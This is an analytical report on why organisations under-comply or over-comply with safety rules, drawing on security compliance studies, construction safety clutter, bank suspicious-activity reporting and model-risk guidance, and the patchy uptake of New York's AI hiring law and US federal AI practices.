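The theory of limited attention comes from research on computer security. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits they saw in complying, both for themselves and for the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that employees' willingness to comply can limit how well any security measure works, so an organisation should manage it like a financial budget.

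Co-author Angela Sasse says in her slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, that the burden employees perceive matters more than the burden anyone could measure, and that the perceived burden builds up from task to task. It includes mental effort, delay and having to restart interrupted work. One of her examples involves spending 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. So whether someone does a two-minute task may depend less on the two minutes than on how many other such tasks they have already done that day.

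The most detailed evidence comes from *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a study of a large energy company based on 126 interviews with its American and British staff and 1,256 survey responses. Half of the employees shared passwords so that colleagues could get into systems quickly, and 53% had used personal unencrypted USB drives for data they considered sensitive. One survey scenario described a team that had a deadline but couldn't open some restricted files, and arranging access would take about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the files to the whole mailing list. The people who chose it rated it the second riskiest option, but they thought missing the deadline would certainly do damage, while a security breach was only possible.

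A lack of effort explained only part of the neglect. Some employees underestimated the risk, believing for example that nobody could recover a deleted file. Others couldn't comply because the encrypted drives the company issued were too small for the files. Managers also tolerated the workarounds. Kirlappos and colleagues mention another company that threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules. To carry out the threat, it would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month.

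Most of these employees cared about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, looked more closely at 118 interviews from the same research. All 118 employees knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. When the official method was too slow or didn't work, some invented their own safeguards, which the security department usually couldn't see. A person who wipes an unencrypted drive after using it has broken the rule but is still trying to achieve its purpose.

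### Why checked tasks crowd out the others

The compliance budget explains why people drop some tasks, but only partly explains which ones. Employees weigh how their choices will affect them personally. Doing a task that leaves a record protects them, while skipping one that leaves no record usually has no consequence for them until something goes wrong.

Suppose a radiologist has 90 minutes in a shift for everything the hospital's AI policy requires. Forms that the compliance office checks every morning take 30 minutes, and reviewing the non-urgent scans takes the other 60. The hospital then adds a 20-minute form, which the compliance office also checks. The new form is clear, but it may be safety clutter, meaning work done in the name of safety that doesn't make anyone safer. If the radiologist does the checked tasks first, 40 minutes remain for the review and a third of the non-urgent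 scans go unread, even though the clause on reviewing them hasn't changed.

Checks often focus on what is easy to record. Kirlappos and colleagues report that organisations tend to monitor whether each employee's permissions to access files are still appropriate, but not whether anyone has a document they shouldn't have. An auditor can compare a list of permissions with a list of jobs in an afternoon, but finding stray copies of a document is much harder, even though those copies cause the harm.

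This evidence shows that organisations check what is convenient to check, but it doesn't show the other half of the argument, that staff neglect other tasks as a result. None of these researchers added a checked task to people's work and measured the effect on unchecked tasks. The evidence also comes mainly from volunteers describing their own behaviour at a few large companies. They may have found it easier to admit that security was a burden than that they had been careless.

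### Telling the two explanations apart

Both theories predict that an organisation will neglect some rules, so finding neglect doesn't show which one is right. They differ more clearly on what happens when somebody changes the rulebook or its enforcement.

| Change | If uncertainty is the cause | If limited attention is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator clarifies one vague rule | Effort on that rule moves closer to what it requires | Little changes, unless the old wording took a lot of time to work out |
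| The organisation adds ten clear, unrelated rules | Effort on the old rules stays the same | Effort on the old rules falls, starting with those that nobody checks |
| Auditors start checking one clear rule | Effort on that rule may rise, and other rules are unaffected | Effort on that rule rises and effort on other rules falls |

The experiment with finance students comes closest to the second test. Extra rules led to more mistakes even though the students faced no inspector, so uncertainty about enforcement can't explain the result. The experiment doesn't quite test the compliance budget either, because the students had no other work to do.

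The energy company's employees are harder to classify. Many knew the rule and broke it anyway, so vagueness was not the main problem. But the uncertainty model predicts that people will ignore even a clear rule if *K* is low enough, and Kirlappos and colleagues found that organisations rarely carried out their threats. Low expected penalties would explain the shared passwords just as well as a shortage of time does, but they don't explain why most employees still took active steps to protect information, or why some wiped their drives.

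The theories also concern different decision-makers. The uncertainty model describes an organisation deciding how much to spend, whereas the compliance budget describes individual employees in the middle of other work. A hospital can spend €70,000 on training that some of its radiologists click through during a night shift.

### How a vague rule can displace a clear one

The two mechanisms can also operate together. Suppose the hospital must meet two requirements, each probably needing €50,000 of effort. The expected penalty is €200,000 for the first and €60,000 for the second, and the hospital has at most €110,000 of staff time for both. If both requirements are clear, it spends about €53,000 on each and stays within the limit.

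Now suppose the first requirement is vague, with a standard deviation of €10,000. The hospital wants to spend about €70,000 on it, which leaves €40,000 for the second. The second requirement is clear and takes €50,000 to meet, so spending €40,000 on it would almost certainly be a waste, and the hospital spends nothing on it. The hospital's total expected cost is then about €135,000, compared with about €153,000 if it fits both requirements into the budget.

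The hospital has stopped applying a clear requirement, whose wording and penalty haven't changed, because the other requirement is vaguely worded. An auditor who looked only at the clear requirement would find nothing wrong with its drafting and might recommend more training or a bigger fine. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has shown how often this happens in practice. But the example suggests that over-compliance does the most damage when it uses staff time that an essential control also needs.

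### Norms, reputation and ignorance

In both theories, people or firms weigh costs and benefits, but these aren't the only reasons to follow a rule. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers of American electroplating and chemical plants about environmental protection. Most of the chemical firms that worried about their reputation went well beyond what the law required, to manage risk and to keep the public's acceptance of their operations. Almost half of all the managers also gave moral or civic reasons for their firms' actions. Over-compliance of this kind can reduce real harm, and firms wouldn't necessarily do less of it if the rules were clearer.

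The managers' explanations may flatter them, but experiments also suggest that people feel some obligation to obey. In the study by Feess and colleagues, participants stole far less often than people concerned only with their expected winnings would have. In *Norms as Obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2024) used a game in which participants divided money and could look up information about the payoffs. According to UniDistance, a Swiss university, participants complied at high rates whether the rule demanded generosity or selfishness. A rule also made them less likely to look for information that would serve their own interests. This fits the idea that people treat a legal rule as settling the matter, and don't just count the penalty as one more disadvantage of breaking it.

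Among radiologists, professional norms could protect the review of non-urgent scans even if inspectors never asked about it. Colleagues help enforce such norms. In the shadow security interviews, 20 employees said their colleagues' actions encouraged them to behave securely. One had a teammate who turned people's screens upside down if they left them unlocked. Norms can also lead people to break a rule, as when the energy company's employees expected each other to share passwords.

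Ignorance is a bigger gap in both theories, because nobody can weigh the burden of a rule they have never heard of. Norms sometimes lead people to follow such a rule anyway. Fifteen of the 118 employees protected information without knowing of any policy that required it. One of them, for example, kept confidential papers off the desk out of general caution. People are less likely to do this with new AI systems, because they have had less time to form habits around them. A radiologist who has never read the AI policy will probably still keep patient records private, but may have no reason to open a scan that the software has marked non-urgent.

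## Where do organisations do more than the rules require, and what does it cost?

Building firms and banks do safety or compliance work that no rule requires. Researchers and regulators have good evidence that this work takes time and money, but much less evidence that it makes anyone less safe. The strongest case for harm comes from banks' reports of suspicious transactions, where too many reports may hide the important ones.

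### Safety clutter on building sites

The term "safety clutter" comes from a 2018 paper by Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker, who offered a theory of how useless safety work builds up through three mechanisms. *Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of construction sites by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, explains the theory. The table gives an example of each mechanism from the construction study and one for the imaginary hospital.

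| Mechanism | On a building site | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication: several activities do the same job | A crew heard about heat hazards in three meetings on one day | Radiologists record each review in the patient's file and again in an AI register |
| Generalisation: a rule spreads beyond the work it suits | A welder took training that had nothing to do with welding | Receptionists whose only AI tool sends appointment reminders take the course on overseeing scans |
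| Over-specification: a simple practice becomes a long procedure | An online hazard analysis took 45 minutes, and many of its steps did not apply | A radiologist who agrees with the software fills in twelve fields to say so |

Clutter builds up because adding a safety task is easier than removing one. Rae and colleagues also noted that accidents and outside pressure often prompt an organisation to add safety work, but few events prompt it to look for work it could drop. One site superintendent told Raheemy and colleagues that managers "just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not".

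Safety practices are even harder to remove because few have been rigorously tested, so a manager who wants to drop a form usually can't prove that it is useless. The manager will probably be blamed if an accident follows, but nobody is blamed for the hours spent filling in the form.

Some clutter also comes from outside the organisation. *New Findings from SHINe*, from RMIT University in Australia, draws on interviews with contractors, clients, trade unions and regulators in the construction industry. It reports that clutter builds up through dealings between these groups, so no single firm can remove it. A hospital could face the same problem if its software provider, insurer and accreditor each wanted a separate risk assessment of the same system.

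### What the construction researchers saw

Raheemy and colleagues wanted a way to recognise clutter in practice. They first held three day-long discussions with 29 safety professionals with a combined 544 years of construction experience. One researcher then spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites in the United States, following crews for full shifts. A pilot had shown that workers struggled to name clutter in the abstract, so the researcher asked them about their current task, including its purpose and how long it took.

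The main finding was that clutter is usually a wasteful part of an activity rather than all of it. For example, a safety briefing may be useful even if repeating it a third time is not. The researchers sorted the waste into 11 types. Nine are fixable faults in how people carry out a useful activity, such as holding a briefing in a trailer long before the work starts. The other two are efforts with no sound basis, either because they rest on a false assumption or because the work has changed since they began.

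This can take a lot of time. One worker spent more than an hour and a half each morning on four forms. Another described a crew that began its first meeting at 6:25 and started the job at 9:25. An electrician said he did "a lot of paper" when he should have been focusing on his work, and that he didn't believe it made anyone safer.

These accounts are good evidence of annoyance and lost time, but the study did not measure accidents. Raheemy and colleagues say more evidence is needed before anyone can claim that clutter causes serious injuries. They argue that clutter uses up capacity, because a supervisor who is filling in forms can't be checking the controls on dangerous work. They chose their sites for variety, so the study can't show how common clutter is. The safety professionals all came from the research alliance that funded the work, and people who join such a group may be unusually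 critical of existing practice.

Clutter and over-compliance overlap, but filling in a useless form is ordinary compliance if the law requires it. The study sorted activities by whether they helped, not by whether the law required them, so it can't show how much of the clutter firms had added by choice.

One worker at the sites complained that he received a dozen near-miss reports every week, more than he could read. He thought people kept submitting them because managers wanted the numbers. A report that warns of a real danger is easy to miss among so many.

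### Banks that cry wolf

Economists have studied the same problem in banking. American banks must report any transaction that they consider suspicious, so that investigators can look for money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a model of how fines affect these reports. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but pays nothing for reporting an honest customer. (Banks once reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, by mistake.)

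The bank never knows for certain whether a transaction is honest. In the model, it files a report when

*β* × *I* × *F* > *c*

Here *β* is the chance that the transaction is money laundering, given what the bank has seen. *I* is the chance that the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, *F* is the fine, and *c* is the cost of filing a report.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. A warning sign appears in 90% of the laundering transfers and 10% of the honest ones.

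| | Laundering | Honest | Total | Chance that a transfer is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 90 | 990 | 1,080 | 1 in 12 |
| No warning sign | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 | 1 in 892 |

A report costs $100 to file, and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering. If the fine is above $24,000, it pays the bank to report the 1,080 transfers with a warning sign. If the fine is above about $1.8 million, it pays to report all 10,000. (The lower threshold ignores the cost of looking for warning signs.)

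The second outcome, in which the bank reports all 10,000 transfers, is much worse for investigators. If they have time for 540 cases, they can expect to find only about five launderers, compared with 45 when the bank files 1,080 reports. The bank has filed about nine times as many reports, but they don't help the government tell which transfers are suspicious, because every transfer is reported.

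Takáts concludes that raising fines at first increases prosecutions and then reduces them. He calls this the "information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue falls once tax rates go too high. With very high fines, the government wins no more cases than it would with no fines, and banks also pay to monitor and report everything.

The model also implies that the best fine is lower when money laundering does more harm. The government investigates serious crimes harder, which gives banks more reason to report, so a smaller fine is enough and a large one leads them to report everything. Takáts therefore suggests lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost of reporting honest customers.

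### Do the data fit?

American figures from the period broadly match the model. FinCEN, the federal agency that receives the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines in 2002, $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant.

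In a 2005 statement that Takáts quotes, FinCEN itself feared that banks were over-complying defensively, increasingly seeing filing more reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

The figures don't prove that extra reports caused the fall in prosecutions. Prosecutions began to fall about three years before FinCEN imposed its first fines, although a broader measure of penalties had already risen sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after the September 2001 attacks. National totals can't show whether a particular investigator missed a launderer because there were so many useless reports.

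A more careful test, using Italian data, gave a more reassuring result. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after an inspection, using other banks as a control group. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention. Contrary to fears raised by the crying wolf theory, the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

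Both sets of findings can be right. In Takáts's model, stronger enforcement improves reporting up to a threshold, and enforcement on Italian banks may have been below that threshold. Inspectors can also look at how a bank chooses what to report, which gives the bank a reason to choose well that a fine for missed cases alone does not.

Lawmakers left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so clearer rules would not easily solve the problem. American banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, and launderers avoid this precise rule by splitting their money into smaller deposits. A vague rule is harder to plan around. Vagueness is less useful where nobody is trying to evade the rule, as in most hospitals.

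If a hospital punished staff only for failing to report an incident, radiologists might report every small disagreement with the AI software. A report of a missed brain bleed would sit among hundreds of reports about trivial differences.

### How guidance on bank models became a rulebook

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan, value investments and work out how much capital they need. A faulty model can lead to large losses. In April 2011, the US central bank (the Federal Reserve) and the supervisor of national banks (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing this risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017.

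The Federal Reserve maintained that its guidance letters did not bind any bank. But one of those letters, SR 11-7, told "all banks" that they "should ensure" their policies were consistent with its principles and with "supervisory expectations", and bank managers read it knowing that the Federal Reserve would be inspecting them.

A senator asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether SR 11-7 was a rule. The GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concluded that it was one for the purposes of a law that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. The GAO accepted that SR 11-7 was non-binding, but held that the law covers non-binding guidance too. It also found that the guidance had a substantial effect on banks, because it could lead them to change how they worked. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators'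 guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, reads too much into the decision by taking it to mean that the guidance carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label".

The best official evidence of over-compliance comes from the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a bulletin for banks with up to $30 billion in assets. The regulator said that people had mistaken a set of guiding principles for detailed requirements. The 2011 guidance called it generally good practice to validate all models fully (check that they work as intended) "at some fixed interval", which some read as every year. As a result, the OCC said, even small banks with simple businesses had carried out full annual validations or set up their own modelling teams without considering whether their risks justified it.

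The bulletin states that the guidance does not require annual validation. The OCC also promised not to criticise a bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated its models, if the bank's choice was reasonable. That promise suggests that banks had feared criticism and did the extra work to avoid it. Some may instead have misread the guidance and believed they were doing the minimum.

Examiners probably added to the confusion. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, complained that agencies interpreted and applied the guidance inconsistently, and called this a barrier to using AI. The group has an interest in lighter supervision, but its complaint has some support, because the OCC said it would repeat its message to its own examination teams so that the whole agency was consistent.

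The OCC did not estimate how many banks had over-complied or what it had cost them, and it did not say that the extra validations were useless. A yearly check that nobody required may still have caught a faulty loan model, so this is evidence of unnecessary cost, not of reduced safety.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter document, SR 26-2. In its cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve said the change reflected 15 years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. The law firm Orrick compared the two versions in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), and the table shows some of the main differences.

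| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | A broad range of quantitative methods | Only "complex" quantitative methods, which leaves out simple spreadsheets and software that follows fixed rules |
| Who validates | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisational structure |
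| Senior managers and auditors | Detailed lists of duties | General principles, such as clear responsibilities |

The new guidance also asks banks to focus their effort on the models that would do the most damage if they were faulty. A bank judges a model's importance by its purpose and by how much business depends on it. For an unimportant model, listing it and monitoring its performance may be enough. This addresses the problem of small banks that fully validated every model.

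The regulators also tried to keep the document from becoming a rulebook again. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote adds that regulators may still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

An examiner can criticise a bank for any weak controls that result from departing from the guidance, but not for the departure itself. The bank still has to guess what an examiner will consider unsafe, now with less detailed guidance to help it, so a cautious bank might keep its annual validations.

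The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if its models are numerous and complex, or if it does business outside traditional community banking. A bank with $5 billion in assets and a complex lending model therefore has to decide first whether the guidance applies to it.

### AI outside the guidance

The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators called them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a statistical system that scores loan applications. For anything excluded, the regulators say in a footnote that banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls.

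The exclusion means a bank no longer has to work out how to validate a chatbot under guidance written for statistical models. *American Banker*'s contributor agrees that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment, but objects that the regulators removed a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI.

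By June 2026, regulators had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cited Reuters. That month, Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must confront the risks even though regulators consider definitive guidance impractical. By October, regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

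Regulators have since begun to fill the gap with material for examiners. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The OCC (2026) has a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" in everyday business such as credit decisions and customer service. Its 16 components include human control, testing, documentation and the extension of model risk management to these systems.

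The exclusion therefore probably created new uncertainty, at least for a time. Banks knew that examiners would ask about AI but not which answers would satisfy them. The newer documents reduce that uncertainty, but banks could still read them too strictly. The OCC describes its controls and risk tiers as "illustrative", but a nervous bank may treat them as requirements, just as small banks under SR 11-7 took "some fixed interval" to mean every year.

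The guidance is also harder to apply to systems that combine models it covers with models it does not. Suppose a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their income to a statistical model, which scores the loan. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. If the language model misreads an income, the score will be wrong. The guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, so a careful bank would check both models, but a bank that wanted to do less could call the language model out of scope.

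Some politicians worry more about neglect than over-compliance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The worry fits the previous section's model of uncertain standards, in which a lower expected penalty can lead an organisation that was doing too much to do nothing. So far, though, the evidence consists of regulators' documents and commentators' predictions, which don't show how banks have changed their controls on generative AI since April.

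### When doing everything is cheaper

Some over-compliance is sensible. *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026) makes this case for Canada, where an organisation that uses AI may face federal rules and different rules in each province. The SCITUS framework combines these rules into one list of controls. Etemad recommends "prudent compliance", which means meeting every requirement that might apply instead of trying to work out the legal minimum.

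He gives three reasons. First, the boundaries between federal and provincial powers are unclear and courts have not tested many of the laws, so an organisation that aims for the minimum may misjudge it. Second, the requirements mostly add to each other and rarely conflict, so he expects meeting them all to cost less than the legal analysis needed to find the minimum. Third, controls such as testing for bias are worth having whether or not a law requires them.

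The second reason depends on the numbers. Doing everything is cheaper when

*E* < *A* + *q* × *L*

where *E* is the cost of the extra controls, *A* is the cost of the legal analysis, *q* is the chance that the analysis is wrong and *L* is the loss if it is. Suppose that an employer could pay a lawyer $20,000 to find the minimum for its AI hiring tool. The advice has a 10% chance of being wrong, which would cost $150,000. The right-hand side comes to $35,000, so extra controls that cost $30,000 are worth it.

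The answer changes if the controls cost $30,000 every year, because they would cost $90,000 over three years, while the employer might need the legal advice only once. Etemad doesn't compare the two costs, so his claim is a reasonable expectation, not a finding. It is most convincing for cheap controls that are set up once, such as a notice telling applicants that the employer uses AI.

Meeting every requirement is also sometimes impossible. Etemad compared 127 requirements and found only two potential conflicts between jurisdictions, which he considers resolvable. But he also describes deeper conflicts between the rules' aims. Testing a system for bias requires data on people's backgrounds, which privacy laws restrict. Publishing exactly how a system sorts visa applications would make it more open but help people cheat it. An organisation that does more than the rules require for one of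 these aims may break a rule that serves the other.

Etemad's third reason separates prudent over-compliance from the defensive kind. Two organisations may have identical policies on paper but test for bias for different reasons. One that wants to treat applicants fairly has a reason to test well, and to drop a test that finds nothing useful, whereas any test that produces a certificate will do for one that only wants to avoid a penalty.

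Lists of controls tend to grow, even when they are well meant. SCITUS had 31 controls in its first version, in June 2025, and 57 in the version of July 2026. Etemad added controls in response to new regulation and new threats from AI agents, so the additions may all be justified. But an organisation that adopted the first version to simplify compliance had 26 more controls to consider about a year later.

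### Evidence from organisations that use AI

The most direct figures on AI deployers also come from Etemad, who gathered data from 15 Canadian organisations, ten of them in the public sector. Those that assessed each AI system separately for every jurisdiction needed 12 to 16 weeks per system. They produced three to five sets of documents, with 60–70% of the content repeated across sets, and still missed an average of 15% of the requirements.

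These organisations therefore repeated some documents while missing other requirements. The repetition resembles the duplication that Rae and colleagues described, although each set of documents may have been legally necessary. Etemad attributes the missed requirements to incomplete coverage, conflicting interpretations and inconsistent documents. He doesn't claim that staff missed them because they were busy writing the same thing several times, which is what a theory of limited attention would predict.

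The sample is small, and Etemad works for Scitus Solutions, so he has an interest in showing that the usual approach works badly. He estimates that his framework would cut the time to between six and eight weeks, but he bases this on illustrative scenarios, not on organisations that tried it. The 15% is also a simple count of requirements, so it doesn't show whether any essential controls were missing.

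Paperwork may also harm safety by making managers feel secure. A commentator in *American Banker* writes that most financial institutions have an AI committee, a policy against unapproved tools and a list of approved ones. These can give the impression that a bank has dealt with a risk even if nobody checks whether staff follow the policy. The warning is plausible, but the article includes no data on banks where this has happened.

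To find out whether over-compliance makes patients less safe, the hospital could introduce the twelve-field form in half of its radiology teams, chosen at random. It would then have to count how many non-urgent scans each team reviews within 24 hours, because this review is the control that protects patients. Counting completed forms would show only that staff had filled them in. If the teams with the form reviewed fewer scans in that time, the form would be making patients less safe as well as taking up staff time.

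## Why are requirements ignored even when the list is short?

New York City's law on AI hiring tools has only three main duties, and the US government's rules for its own riskiest AI systems have seven, yet organisations have a patchy record of applying both. In each case, the organisation decides for itself whether the requirements cover its AI system, and that decision seems to matter more than the number of requirements.

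### Three duties for employers in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law firm DLA Piper summarises what the law requires in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer that uses a covered tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses and how to ask for an alternative.

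The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb from federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published ratio as evidence against the employer.

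Not every hiring tool is covered. The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's score or ranking alone
- gives the score more weight than any other criterion
- uses the score to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

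Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, as Wright and colleagues point out. Suppose one employer weights the software's score at 40%, an interview at 30% and a written test at 30%. The tool is covered because its score outweighs each of the others. A second employer weights the score and the interview at 50% each. It relies more on the software than the first, but on a plain reading the tool is not covered, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview.

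The second employer's software may in practice decide who gets the job. If interviewers give almost everyone 7 or 8 out of 10, the interview can separate two candidates by only half a point in the final score. If the software's scores range from 2 to 9, it can separate them by three and a half points.

### What 391 employers published

Five months after the law took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

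These figures look like mass disobedience, but Wright and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. They call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for it. The employer may:

1. not use a covered tool
2. use one without having heard of the law
3. have decided that its tool is out of scope
4. still be looking for an auditor
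5. have done the audit but kept the results private to limit its legal risk
6. have sent the notice by email or post, which the law allows
7. have posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

The first and sixth explanations involve no breach. The third may or may not, depending on whether the employer read the definition correctly.

The true rate of compliance depends on a number that nobody has. If *u* is the share of the 391 employers that use a covered tool, and all 18 employers with audits are among them, the share of covered employers that posted an audit is

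18 / (391 × *u*)

| Share of employers with a covered tool | Number of employers | Share of these that posted an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 20 | 92% |
| 10% | about 39 | 46% |
| 50% | about 196 | 9% |

The same search results are therefore consistent with both near-perfect compliance and near-total neglect. Surveys suggest that AI is widespread in recruitment, which makes the first row hard to believe, but the surveys don't measure how many employers use tools that meet the law's definition.

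Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law had also led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools, even without enforcement. These employers have no audit to post because the law changed their behaviour. It is unclear whether their applicants are better off, since no law requires employers to disclose the bias of their human recruiters.

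Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have kept them private or decided that their tools were out of scope. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, whereas a discrimination case could cost far more. Employers would therefore have had a reason to withhold bad results, and one that suspects its tool is biased may prefer not to audit it.

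### What the city's checks missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The department relied on complaints, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper, the review called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's auditors found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about AI hiring tools never reached the department. The department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They blamed poor procedure, because the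 department hadn't used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The 17 problems may involve fewer than 17 companies, since one company can have several. If all 32 companies had posted audits, as DLA Piper's description implies, they had already accepted that the law applied to them, so a decision that they were exempt can't explain their mistakes. Weak checking or the difficulty of doing a proper audit might.

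The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reported that the department had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that published a flawed audit was therefore more likely to be caught than one that published nothing.

Ignoring even a clear rule can be cheaper than following it when checks are rare, as with the hospital's training budget. If an audit costs $20,000 a year and the penalty for going without one is the full $547,500, ignoring the law is cheaper whenever the chance of paying that penalty is below about 3.7%. That threshold rises if publishing the audit might also prompt a discrimination case.

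The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities. If many more employers post audits while the duties and the definition stay the same, that will be good evidence that weak enforcement was a large part of the problem.

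### Seven practices for federal agencies

The federal rules come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum also known as M-25-21. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued it in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, health or access to public services.

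| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the AI before deployment and plan for the risks |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, likely effects and costs |
| Monitoring | Watch for poor performance and harmful effects |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the AI |
| Human oversight | Arrange suitable oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable |
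| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

The memorandum calls for the minimum number of requirements needed for trustworthy AI, and for people to be able to understand and carry them out. The requirements were also familiar because, according to the legal website Just Security, an earlier memorandum had required agencies to adopt similar practices from December 2024 or stop using the AI.

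The count of seven requirements slightly understates what an agency must do, because one of them, the impact assessment, has seven components of its own. These include a review by someone who did not help to develop the AI and a signature from the official who accepts the risk. An agency that does everything except the independent review has not completed the assessment.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had adopted the practices for each high-impact use. They had to safely stop any use that did not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer waived one or more practices for that system. The officer can grant a waiver only after finding that following the practice would increase risks overall or unacceptably hinder critical operations.

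### What agencies did by the deadline

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline and published the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Documented the practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Said it had adopted every practice; listed one high-impact use |
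| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with monitoring plans unfinished and no independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
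| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Published no update |

NASA had one use to document and the State Department had two, but neither finished. Veterans Affairs had 90 uses with nine fields to fill in for each, or 810 entries. Having too many requirements to apply therefore doesn't seem to explain why agencies fell behind.

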